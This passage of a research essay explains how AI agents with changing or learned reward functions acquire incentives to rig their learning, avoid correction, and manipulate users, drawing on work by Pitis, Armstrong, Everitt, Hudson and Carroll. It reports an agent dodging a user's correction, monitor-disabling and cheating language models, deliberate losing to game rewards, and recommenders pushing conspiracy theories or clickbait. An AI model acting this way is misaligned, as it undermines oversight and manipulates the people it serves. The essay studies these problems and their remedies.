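Dynamic consistency also gives the combined objective a discount factor of its own, γ. If we add first and then discount, the advantage is

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

The two expressions must be equal. Let A be a random mixture of two policies, with the odds set so that A and B have equal value under the first objective but not under the second. Then D₁ is zero, and the equation reduces to w₂γ₂D₂ = γw₂D₂, so γ₂ = γ. Different odds make A and B equal under the second objective instead, which gives γ₁ = γ. So the objectives must have the same discount factor, which contradicts the assumption that they can have any discount factors.

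The Procrastinator's Peril has only one state, so an ordinary reward function gives each action, play or work, the same reward every day. Some policy that repeats a single action forever is then optimal, so no ordinary reward function can make playing once and then working better than every other plan. For that plan to be the best, the reward for play has to fall after the agent has played, so it has to depend on the past.

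### Multiplying each weight by its discount factor

The proof assumes that the weights stay the same over time. Pitis shows that all the conditions can hold at once if the weights can depend on what has happened so far. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor.

In the Procrastinator's Peril, both weights start at 1. After a day of play, the weight is 0.5 on the play objective and 0.9 on the work objective. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

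Adding the 0.50 that the agent earned on the first day to these scores gives 3.20 and 3.18, the sums in the first table. The new weights keep the agent's later comparisons consistent with the totals it calculated at the start, unlike the moving weights of the real-time objective. If a discount factor depends on the agent's actions, these weights do too, but the agent gains nothing by shifting them because its original weights on the totals never change.

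The method needs little memory. After 30 days of choosing between work and play, there are more than a billion possible histories, but the agent has to store only one number per objective. It updates the number yᵢ for objective i by the rule

yᵢ ← yᵢ · γᵢ / γ,

where γ is again the combined discount factor. The theorem doesn't determine γ, and Pitis calls the choice a normative question. It has no effect on the agent's plan here, because dividing every weight by the same number leaves the order of its options unchanged.

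Millner and Heal had already derived this rule for weights in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016), a reply to Jackson and Yariv. They distinguish time consistency, which means that a group keeps to its plans, from time invariance, which means that it ranks future rewards the same way whatever the date. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency requires both. A group that gives up time invariance can keep to its plans without a dictator, provided its weights change exactly as the rule specifies.

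The distinction also affects how to read an experiment by Jackson and Yariv, in which participants chose streams of rewards for other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that the participants made only one-off choices. Nobody received the first part of a chosen stream and then had the chance to reconsider, so the experiment couldn't show whether people abandon their plans.

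Recent work has turned to computing the best plan. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) considers two owners of a hotel that earns each $3 million a year. An expansion would cost each of them $1 million once and raise each owner's yearly earnings to $6 million. One owner has a discount factor of 2/3 and the other has a discount factor of 1/3.

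| When they expand | Value to the patient owner ($ million) | Value to the impatient owner ($ million) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The sum is highest if the hotel expands after two years. An agent that redid the calculation from scratch each year would always choose to wait another two years, so the hotel would never expand. An agent without memory could instead expand with a probability of one quarter each year. The expected sum would then be 13.67, which is better than never expanding but worse than the best plan.

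Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can always achieve the highest sum by counting its steps, without making random choices. Their algorithm finds such a plan in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless two discount factors are very close. Looking for the best plan without memory is no easier, because deciding whether any such plan reaches a given sum is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

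Close discount factors are a problem because the less patient party's influence fades very slowly. In one of the paper's examples, the discount factors are 100/199 and 101/201, both about 0.5025, and the best plan changes only after about 120,000 steps.

Keeping track of time matters for a single objective too if it doesn't discount at a constant rate. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) studies agents with hyperbolic discounting, which a mixture of constant rates can produce. The paper's agent has a policy that depends on how much time has passed, so it can keep to the plan that was best at the start. It outperformed an earlier method that used the same policy at all times, both in a simple test environment and on Atari games.

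### Should the first plan bind later ones?

The drawback of Pitis's solution is that the weights at the first step determine everything that follows and eventually give the most patient objective lasting control. After ten days in the Procrastinator's Peril, the weight on play is only 0.3% of the weight on work. Bahmani and colleagues' algorithm uses this to find the long-run policy by doing what is best for the most patient party and considering the others, in order of patience, only to break ties.

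This may be acceptable if the objectives stay the same. It is harder to defend if people change, because the agent would keep serving the wishes they had on the first day. Pitis considers this a strong case against using dynamic consistency to settle a policy for the distant future, and compares doing so to making the present generation carry out its ancestors' preferences.

Giving each generation a positive weight doesn't help much. With infinitely many generations, the weights have to shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite, so beyond some point all the remaining generations together have too little weight to overturn a choice that the earlier ones care about. Pitis also considers ignoring time and choosing the policy that does best on average over all the steps. In the Procrastinator's Peril, this policy is to work every day. The first planner then gets 3.00 instead of the 3.20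 available from playing once, and no later planner gains anything, since they would all have endless work ahead either way.

Strotz was unsure which date's preferences should have authority, writing that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals." As a practical compromise, he would trust people to divide their resources between future dates, as long as none of those dates was close. For example, Mr Smith in 1955 could decide how to share his savings between the Mr Smiths of 1960 and 1970, because neither choice offered him immediate pleasure. Strotz worried about decisions that gave people a benefit now in exchange for a loss later.

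Millner and Heal think the answer depends on whether the same people are present throughout. In one of their examples, a planner divides an inheritance equally between twins, Ada and Bertha. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who then weighted the twins equally again and considered only the future would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, and it would reward spending early. Under the consistent rule, Ada's weight has fallen over the ten years, so the planner leaves Bertha's savings alone.

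Their other example is a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. In each period, the citizens alive at the time decide how much to extract, and they disagree about how much future citizens matter. Millner and Heal expect each generation to weigh its members' opinions again, because the people who made the earlier plan are no longer there to defend it. They are describing how such decisions happen and don't claim that it is right.

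An assistant that serves the same two people for years resembles the planner with the twins. A single person whose values change is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* is mainly about people who have lasting concerns and make a series of choices that serve those concerns badly. It allows that someone who has changed so much that no such concerns remain may be unable to avoid choosing inconsistently. The procrastinator does have lasting concerns, since it has the same two objectives every day, and its choices serve their sum badly. If Alice comes to reject her first instruction for good reasons, it is much less clear that holding her to it serves her.

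### Historical discounting

Pitis proposes two compromises. The simpler one lets a plan run for N steps and then resets the weights. The reset lowers the plan's value to the first planner only slightly, because distant rewards count for little. In the Procrastinator's Peril, playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth 3.09, more than the 3.00 from working forever. The drawback is that the agent plays again after every reset.

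Pitis prefers a gradual version called historical discounting, in which the agent blends its inherited weights with present ones at every step:

yᵢ ← η · (yᵢ · γᵢ / γ) + (1 − η) · wᵢ.

Here wᵢ is objective i's weight under present preferences, and η is a number between 0 and 1. The agent follows the first step's weights forever if η = 1, and uses only its present weights, as the procrastinator does, if η = 0.

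To test the rule, Pitis changes the agent's play objective from the usual one over the first ten steps and keeps the work objective fixed. By the end, the agent values play only after nine steps without any, and its discount factor for play has risen to 0.9. The last column of the table gives the value of each resulting plan under the agent's preferences at the first step.

| η | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
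|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.30 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
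| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

The first planner loses about 18% of the best possible value at η = 0 but only about 1% at η = 0.95, where the agent still moves on to the occasional play that it later comes to want. As η rises, the later planners have to wait longer for their preferred routine. The table doesn't give the value of each plan to these later planners, so it can't show which η is the best compromise.

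The combined discount factor γ, which made no difference under the original rule, now affects what the agent does. The agent divides the inherited weights by γ, so a smaller γ makes them larger relative to the present weights it adds to them. If preferences don't change, the procrastinator starts work on the second day only if η is above 0.9 when γ is 0.9, or above about 0.83 when γ is 0.5. Designers who use historical discounting therefore have to choose γ and η themselves, because Pitis's axioms don't determine either value.

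## What if the agent learns its reward function while acting?

So far, the agent has known all the reward functions from the start. An agent that doesn't yet know which one applies can learn from people as it works, but its actions may affect what it learns.

A page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example of a robot that has to deliver an item to its user's home or office. The robot assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting it at home. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1, and delivering it to the wrong place is worth 0. The route to the user's home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user would correct the robot if they saw it going the wrong way.

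Suppose the robot always maximises the reward function that currently seems most likely. Under the "home" function, avoiding the user is worth 1, because the robot will then go home. Meeting the user is worth only 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office. The robot would therefore take a detour that reduced its reward by up to 0.4 to avoid being corrected.

One remedy is to score the robot by what it believes about the reward function after all its interactions with the user. Going home without meeting the user is then worth 0.6 on average, and meeting the user is worth 1, so the robot would give up as much as 0.4 in reward to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents with this kind of objective and shows that it can go badly wrong when the agent's actions affect which reward function it ends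 up with.

### A child asks for career advice

In their model, a learning process ρ is a rule that takes the complete history h of a run, meaning all its actions and observations, and gives a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R. The score of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h),

where ξ is the agent's prior, its initial beliefs about its environment, and R(h) is the total that R gives to the whole run. Unlike the real-time objective, this one doesn't switch between reward functions from step to step. The function that the agent ends up with judges everything, including what the agent did before learning it.

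The paper's main example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the reward function for whichever career that parent recommends. The banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1, because rewards come more easily to bankers in this example. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both functions.

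| Action | Score by the banker function | Score by the doctor function | Function the child ends up with | Child's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child asks the mother, although both reward functions give 1 point more for asking the father. The cause is the same as in the flattery example. The banker function is the doctor function plus 9, and the child collects those 9 points by choosing which function to learn. Without them, the child would get 0 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, so it would ask the father.

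### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. The stronger one is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each environment μ its own probabilities for the reward functions, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

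The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function goes with that environment.

The weaker property concerns averages. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R be the average of the reward functions that remain possible after history h, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if, from any earlier point hₘ in the run, the expected result

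Σ_h P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, explains the weaker property with a coin that someone has tossed but nobody has seen. Heads selects one reward function and tails another. An agent that looks at the coin gathers evidence and will become certain of one function, but beforehand each is equally likely, so looking doesn't change the average. An agent that turns the coin to heads determines the answer itself, which does change the average.

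The child's learning rule can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| Child's prior | Chance of learning "banker" from the mother | Chance of learning "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
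| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

With the second prior, neither parent is more likely to say "banker", so the child can't shift the average either way. But no fact about the parents determines which function is right. If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker function without knowing what the father would have said. The banker function must therefore be right in the environment where the father would have said "doctor". By the same reasoning, if the father says "doctor", the doctor function must be right in that environment. The two functions can't both be right there, so no rule η exists.

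The second case is also fragile, because the process would become riggable if the child overheard the parents disagreeing before choosing whom to ask. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that an uninfluenceable process is stable under extra information, so it doesn't have this weakness.

Neither property ensures that the agent learns the right thing. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a hypothetical AI system that asks two guards, one honest and one a liar, whether people prefer cake or death. Asking a guard at random and believing the answer is a sound learning process by these definitions, even though the guard may be lying. It is not sound to work out which guard is honest and then believe that guard, because once the system expects the honest guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide, it can leave without asking or force the guard to say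 "death".

A commenter on the post raises a different problem. Suppose the reward function counts how often a teacher smiles, and the agent can't change that function. The learning process is trivially unriggable, but the agent has an incentive to drug the teacher, so unriggability doesn't protect the people whose behaviour the reward function measures.

### What the theorems rule out

Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" to another if every possible outcome of the second is better than every possible outcome of the first, according to every reward function the agent could learn. They state in Proposition 6 that the best policy under an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward in this way.

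This test is much stricter than comparing expected totals, and the delivery robot shows why some extra strictness is needed. Suppose asking the user reduces the total reward by 0.1. If the robot asks and obeys, its expected total is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 under the home function and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 under the office function. If it instead went home with probability 0.6 and to the office otherwise, without asking, it would average 0.6 and 0.4. Asking therefore scores lower under both functions.

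Yet asking is sensible. The home function matters only if the user wants the item at home, and in that case asking earns 0.9 while guessing earns 0.6. If the user wants it at the office, asking earns 0.9 and guessing earns 0.4. Each function's expected total also includes situations where that function is the wrong one. Fixed weights on these totals would preserve agreement between the functions, but the robot would go straight home and never ask.

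Proposition 6 does not rule out all bad behaviour. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its reward is 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch and loses on purpose.

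A small penalty for pressing the switch makes the example worse. If both reward functions subtract 0.1 for pressing it, an agent that presses it and always loses scores 0.9, which is better than playing to win unless the agent wins more than 90% of its games. If the agent left the switch alone and lost in exactly the same way, both reward functions would give 0.1 more, however the coin landed. The proposition doesn't exclude this waste, because its test compares every outcome of one policy with every outcome of the other, including outcomes from different coin tosses.

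Uninfluenceability, the stronger property, isn't a complete answer either. Theorem 4 in the paper states that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions, and therefore the same best policies. So reversing the chess game is also optimal under some uninfluenceable process. That process relies on environments in which the coin would have landed differently if the agent had pressed the switch, and on strange reward functions. For example, in the counterpart of the child's second case, the right function when both parents would say "banker" is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. Designers also have to check that the link between facts and reward functions makes sense.

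By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another without changing how the agent learns. It is affine if it turns a mixture of two functions into the same mixture of their replacements.

The relabelling clause limits what the theorem implies about any particular agent. Without the penalty for asking the mother, the child's process is still riggable, but the child sacrifices nothing because each function gives the same score whichever parent the child asks. Subtracting a point from both functions when the child asks the mother is a relabelling, and it produces the failure. The theorem guarantees that such a set of functions exists for every riggable process, but not that the designers' own functions are such a set.

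If a learning process is riggable, there is some point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different average reward functions. The proof relabels the functions so that every one gives 1 point more for a′ than for a. After the relabelling, the average function learned after a gives 1 for a and 2 for a′, while the one learned after a′ gives −1 for a and 0 for a′. The agent would get 1 from a and 0 from a′, so it chooses a, even though every function ranks a lower.

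### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the child example on a 4-by-3 grid. The agent can collect money, worth 10 under the banker function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function. Both functions subtract 0.1 for each turn. Entering a parent's square counts as asking that parent, and the first answer fixes the reward function. If the agent never asks, it gives each function a probability of one half.

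They trained two kinds of agent with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. The standard agent learns from whichever parent it asks first. The other agent uses the paper's counterfactual repair, which here means that the right reward function is the one the mother would name, whether or not the agent asks her. The true score in the table also uses the mother's answer.

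| Agent's prior about the parents | What the standard agent does | Score by its own objective | True score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
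| They agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but the banker function only takes full effect once she has said it. The agent sacrifices reward with certainty by spending four extra turns on the visit, which lowers its reward by 0.4 under both functions.

In the second row, either parent's answer would commit the agent to getting the stethoscope. If the agent doesn't ask, the banker function keeps half the weight, so getting the money counts as 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9. The doctor function gives no reward for money, so the agent's true score is −0.1, the penalty for one turn.

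The third row is the unriggable case. The father is closer than the mother, so asking him saves two turns. When the parents agree, asking him does no harm and the average score is 5.2. When they disagree, the agent collects the wrong object and its true score is −0.3. The average of the two scores is 2.45.

These results mostly confirm that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the policies one can work out by hand for an agent with only 36 possible states. The true scores also depend on the designers' decision to treat the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent in the third row would have done nothing wrong.

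### The counterfactual repair and its price

The paper illustrates the fix with an envelope. If an agent has to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write that function itself. Suppose instead that it has to maximise the function that someone would have put there if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own function in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about which function that person would have chosen.

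In general, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and use the reward functions that the agent would have learned by following it:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The formula doesn't include the policy the agent actually follows, so the new process is uninfluenceable whatever the original was like. If the child's default is to ask the mother, the banker function applies whatever the child does. The child then compares 9 with 10 and visits the father, whose answer no longer matters.

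If the default were to ask the father, the doctor function would apply instead, so the default policy determines the child's career. Like the inaction policy in Carroll and colleagues' model, it looks technical but can determine whose wishes count.

The agent must also predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues argue that the agent can learn to do this if people respond in the same stable way in the real and hypothetical cases. But the agent may ignore a real correction, which they consider a serious drawback. Suppose a user sees the agent damage something and adds a rule against it. Under the default policy there would have been no damage and no new rule, so the agent has no reason to follow the rule.

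Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". To avoid rigging, designers have to settle much of the process in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Reward learning is attractive largely because settling such details in advance is hard, and people usually notice mistakes in a reward function only after the agent has exploited them.

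The paper also describes an algebraic repair, which adds a correction after each action so that the average reward function matches what the default policy would have produced. Suppose that the default action always selects function R, while another action selects R or R′ by a fair coin flip. After the second action, the corrected function is 1.5R − 0.5R′ if the coin selects R and 0.5R + 0.5R′ if it selects R′, which average to R. But the first function gives R′ a negative weight, so the agent would gain by lowering R′. The correction makes the process unriggable, but an agent could end up working against one of the aims it was supposed to learn.

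### Learning the user's aim directly

Everitt and colleagues describe a second kind of uninfluenceable learning, called direct learning. The agent tries to maximise the reward function the user has in mind and treats everything the user says or does as evidence about it. The agent gains nothing by forcing the user to say "banker", because a forced answer is poor evidence. *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms* translates between this model and that of Armstrong and colleagues, where the user's true reward function is part of the environment.

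The agent never observes the true reward function, so it can't learn from experience how the user's behaviour relates to that function. The designers have to specify this relationship. They often assume that users act roughly rationally in pursuit of their aims, but this may not be true of a user whom the agent has deceived or pressured. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

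Either kind of uninfluenceable agent can also have too strong an incentive to gather information. For example, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Interrogation helps the agent learn the true reward function sooner without changing which function is true, so neither of Armstrong and colleagues' properties rules it out.

Assistance games put direct learning into practice. A person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows it. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), the reward function is chosen at random before the game starts, so the assistant can't alter it. Its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions, while earlier work had mostly used about ten or fewer. That makes the approach more practical, though the assistant still depends on a good model of how people behave.

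*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference change between rounds. Each round's reward depends on the preference in that round, as in the real-time objective. If the assistant could cause those changes, and not just learn about them, it would again have an incentive to influence the person's preference.

### Systems that people can still correct

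RLHF, the usual way of training language models, doesn't meet these conditions. People compare replies that the model itself wrote, so its behaviour affects the data that determine its reward. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how this can distort what training rewards. They first trained a model to write good replies when it used the word "AI" and poor ones when it didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human judges, then ranked the replies by helpfulness and harmlessness.

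When two replies differed mainly in whether they contained the word "AI", the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one without it 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the reply with the word higher in 76.9% of similar pairs. Further training on this reward raised the share of replies containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. The existing defences that Hahm and colleagues tried either failed to stop the effect or made the replies worse. They deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, so this is evidence that a model's outputs can steer reward learning, not that models plan to do so.

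*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes removing the incentive from the training of a system that only makes predictions. The system's developers would never reward, rank or select versions of it because of what their predictions caused in the world. For example, the developers couldn't choose between versions by measuring each one's prediction errors after release, because this could favour a version that made the world easier to predict.

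Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise. The agent uses an uninfluenceable learning process but plans as if that process will never change. The agent then has no reason to stop people from replacing the process if the process causes trouble.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, develops a similar idea into a method for making almost any goal open to revision. The agent first gets the option of refusing any update to its goal at no cost. It then receives the reward

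R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if it accepts updates, and the same without δ if it refuses.

Here Q is the total the agent expects under its original goal if it takes action a in state s and refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent chooses each action for this immediate reward alone.

In one of Hudson's examples, a robot may receive a shutdown request on the way to its target. It could take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Under the original goal, its best option is to go straight to the target and refuse to shut down. The detour is worse because it takes time. Under the new goal, accepting a shutdown earns δ more than refusing, so the robot goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that this method works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, with no loss of performance before the first update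 request.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut down any model whose reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When the prompt told the models that their goal was to pass and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases, so accepting correction didn't improve the goal itself. The test changed only the prompt, and training on the transformed goal might give different results.

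Hudson's agent also lacks the delivery robot's incentive to seek correction. It scores each action as if its current goal won't change, so it has no reason to resist a correction or to seek one. A robot with this kind of goal wouldn't avoid the user's restaurant, but it also wouldn't give up any reward to stop there and ask.

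## When does it pay to change the person, and does a shorter horizon prevent it?

Hudson's agent stays open to correction partly because it chooses each action for its immediate reward alone. A similar restriction might stop an agent from changing the person it serves. Changing someone often lowers reward now and raises it later, so an agent that ignores later reward has less reason to do it. Whether this works depends on when the losses and gains in reward occur, and on whether the agent's training excludes later reward as fully as its designers think.

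### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues compare policies by the sequence of reward functions that the person goes through. The inaction policy, π_noop, gives each possible sequence some probability. A policy π influences the person if it gives the sequences different probabilities:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).

An objective creates an incentive for influence, in the sense used here, if and only if all its optimal policies influence the person.

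The person may also change if the assistant does nothing. If Alice would have lost her taste for fast food anyway, an assistant that preserves it is influencing her. The definition also doesn't separate good influence from bad, so it covers therapy as well as flattery.

Carroll and colleagues define incentives for influence broadly enough to include accidental side effects. In their example, an objective rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change the person, the objective creates an incentive for influence, even though the agent gains nothing from the change. Earlier work mostly used a narrower definition, under which an agent has an incentive to control something only if controlling it directly would affect its score. That work often assumed that accidental changes are fairly harmless. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition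 because they doubt this assumption holds in many real settings, including recommender systems.

### How soon influence pays for itself

The incentive to influence Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, depends on the horizon. As before, he initially scores being left alone at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. Once influenced, he scores being left alone at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. If the system then does nothing for one step, his natural reward function returns.

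| Horizon | Real-time score for always showing conspiracy theories | Real-time score for always leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The first conspiracy theory lowers the total reward by 110 points, because Bob gives −100 instead of 10. Each later one raises it by 90 points, because he gives 100 instead of 10. It takes two later steps to make up for the loss, so under the real-time objective the system leaves Bob alone over two steps and influences him over three or more. In an endless run with a discount factor γ, influencing him increases the total discounted reward if 90γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 110, that is, if γ is above 0.55.

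Both reward functions counted against the influence in the flattery example, but here their results conflict. Over three steps, constant influence totals −300 under Bob's natural reward function and 300 under his acquired one, while inaction totals 30 and −300, respectively. Anyone who objects to the influence has to argue that Bob's natural function has more authority, or that the system had no right to change him. The same numbers apply to Diana and her personal trainer, so a system optimizing the real-time objective starts nudging her at the same horizon.

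### Why long horizons favour influence

Bob's case is an example of a more general pattern. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues applies to a finite, deterministic DR-MDP with exactly two reward functions, one that the person starts with and one that they can acquire. The person changes only if the agent takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and the change is permanent.

Let a be the highest long-run average real-time reward per step that the agent can earn without influencing the person, and let b be a long-run average it can earn after influencing them. If b is greater than a, then once the horizon is long enough, every policy that is optimal for the real-time objective influences the person.

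The proof works because the agent loses a limited amount of reward to gain influence, while the benefit keeps growing with the horizon. The agent needs a fixed number of steps to reach the point of influence, so it can lose only a fixed amount of reward, K, on the way. After that, its average reward is higher by b − a per step, and it recovers the loss in about K/(b − a) steps. If a change loses 1,000 points and then raises the average from 10 to 11 per step, the agent recovers the loss after about 1,000 steps. With a long enough horizon, the agent will accept any finite loss for any lasting increase in average reward, however small.

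The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because inaction restores his natural reward function. But the same reasoning applies, since the system can keep him influenced and earn 100 per step instead of 10.

Like the flattery result, this one depends on comparing scores from different selves. Subtracting 91 from every score Bob gives after being influenced would lower b from 100 to 9, and influencing him would then not increase reward at any horizon.

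### Why a shorter horizon can make things worse

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon.

Short horizons have two advantages. The first is that they limit what the agent can do. Talking someone into a complicated belief might take twenty conversations. An agent whose training runs last five conversations can never complete the process in training, so it can't learn that doing so increases its reward. The second advantage, which Bob's case shows, is that a shorter horizon leaves less time for influence to make up for the reward the agent gives up to exert it.

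The remaining effect favours long horizons, because some influence raises reward immediately and does its damage later. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives a reward of 2 for news and 3 for clickbait. After seeing any clickbait, the user permanently gives 1 for news and 0 for clickbait.

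With a horizon of one step, the system shows clickbait, because clickbait earns 3 points and news earns 2. (Carroll and colleagues count this as influence, although their formal definition leaves out the reward function that the last action produces.) Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns at most 3 + 9 = 12 points, while showing only news earns 20. The best plan earns 21 by showing news nine times and clickbait last, when there is no later reward to lose.

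A system that keeps replanning may never reach that end. If it always looks two steps ahead, its best plan is news today and clickbait tomorrow, which earns 5 points. But the next day it makes the same plan again, so it shows news forever. The agent in the Procrastinator's Peril also keeps putting something off, but here the delay benefits the user. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

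All three effects appear in an example from the paper's appendix. The agent chooses between inaction and influence at the first step and has to keep to its choice. Inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, after which the person's reward function changes. It then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step. An app that is tedious to learn, then exciting, then gradually less so might follow this pattern. For horizons of two or more steps, influence has a total of

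−½H² + 11½H − 41.

| Horizon | Total for influence | Total for inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |
| 20 | −11 | 20 |

With a horizon of one step, the agent can't change the reward function. With 2 to 5 steps it can, but doing so isn't optimal. Changing the reward function is optimal from 6 to 15 steps, but from 16 steps onwards the long-term drawbacks outweigh the benefit. A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create an incentive to change the reward function, while cutting it from 10 to 5 would remove that incentive.

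Whether influence earns more reward can keep changing as the horizon grows. In another constructed case, influence earns 1 at every step. Without influence, the agent earns a small amount ε, less than 1, at the first step and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence earns more over three steps (3 versus 2 + ε) but less over four (4 versus 4 + ε), and it continues to earn more at odd horizons and less at even ones. Theorem 1 doesn't apply because the long-run average reward is 1 either way. Carroll and colleagues think such repeated switching is very unlikely in practice.

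A more realistic worry is that one system may be able to influence people in several ways, each of which increases its reward over a different range of horizons. A recommender with a longer horizon might stop using clickbait but learn to make its users addicted. No single horizon then prevents both, unless there is a gap between the two ranges.

### Looking only one step ahead

The myopic objective uses the shortest possible horizon. At each step, the agent picks the action that scores highest under the current reward function and ignores everything afterwards.

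This works in the flattery example, where both functions score inaction 5 points higher, so the agent never flatters. The agent also leaves Bob alone if he starts with his natural function. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the agent keeps showing him conspiracy theories, because he scores them at 100. The agent also shows clickbait to a trusting user, and it chooses x followed by y when the reward function changes by itself.

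Myopia also rules out good influence that takes time. The myopic agent would never offer the depressed patient a therapy session, because a free week always gets a higher immediate reward. A tutor that judged each lesson only by how the student felt during it would have a similar problem.

A shorter horizon does not remove influence that works within a single step. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a language model that infers a user's views and tailors its reply to win approval. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve people's well-being, makes the related argument that single-session ratings used as training data favour replies that validate the user, even at the expense of longer-term outcomes.

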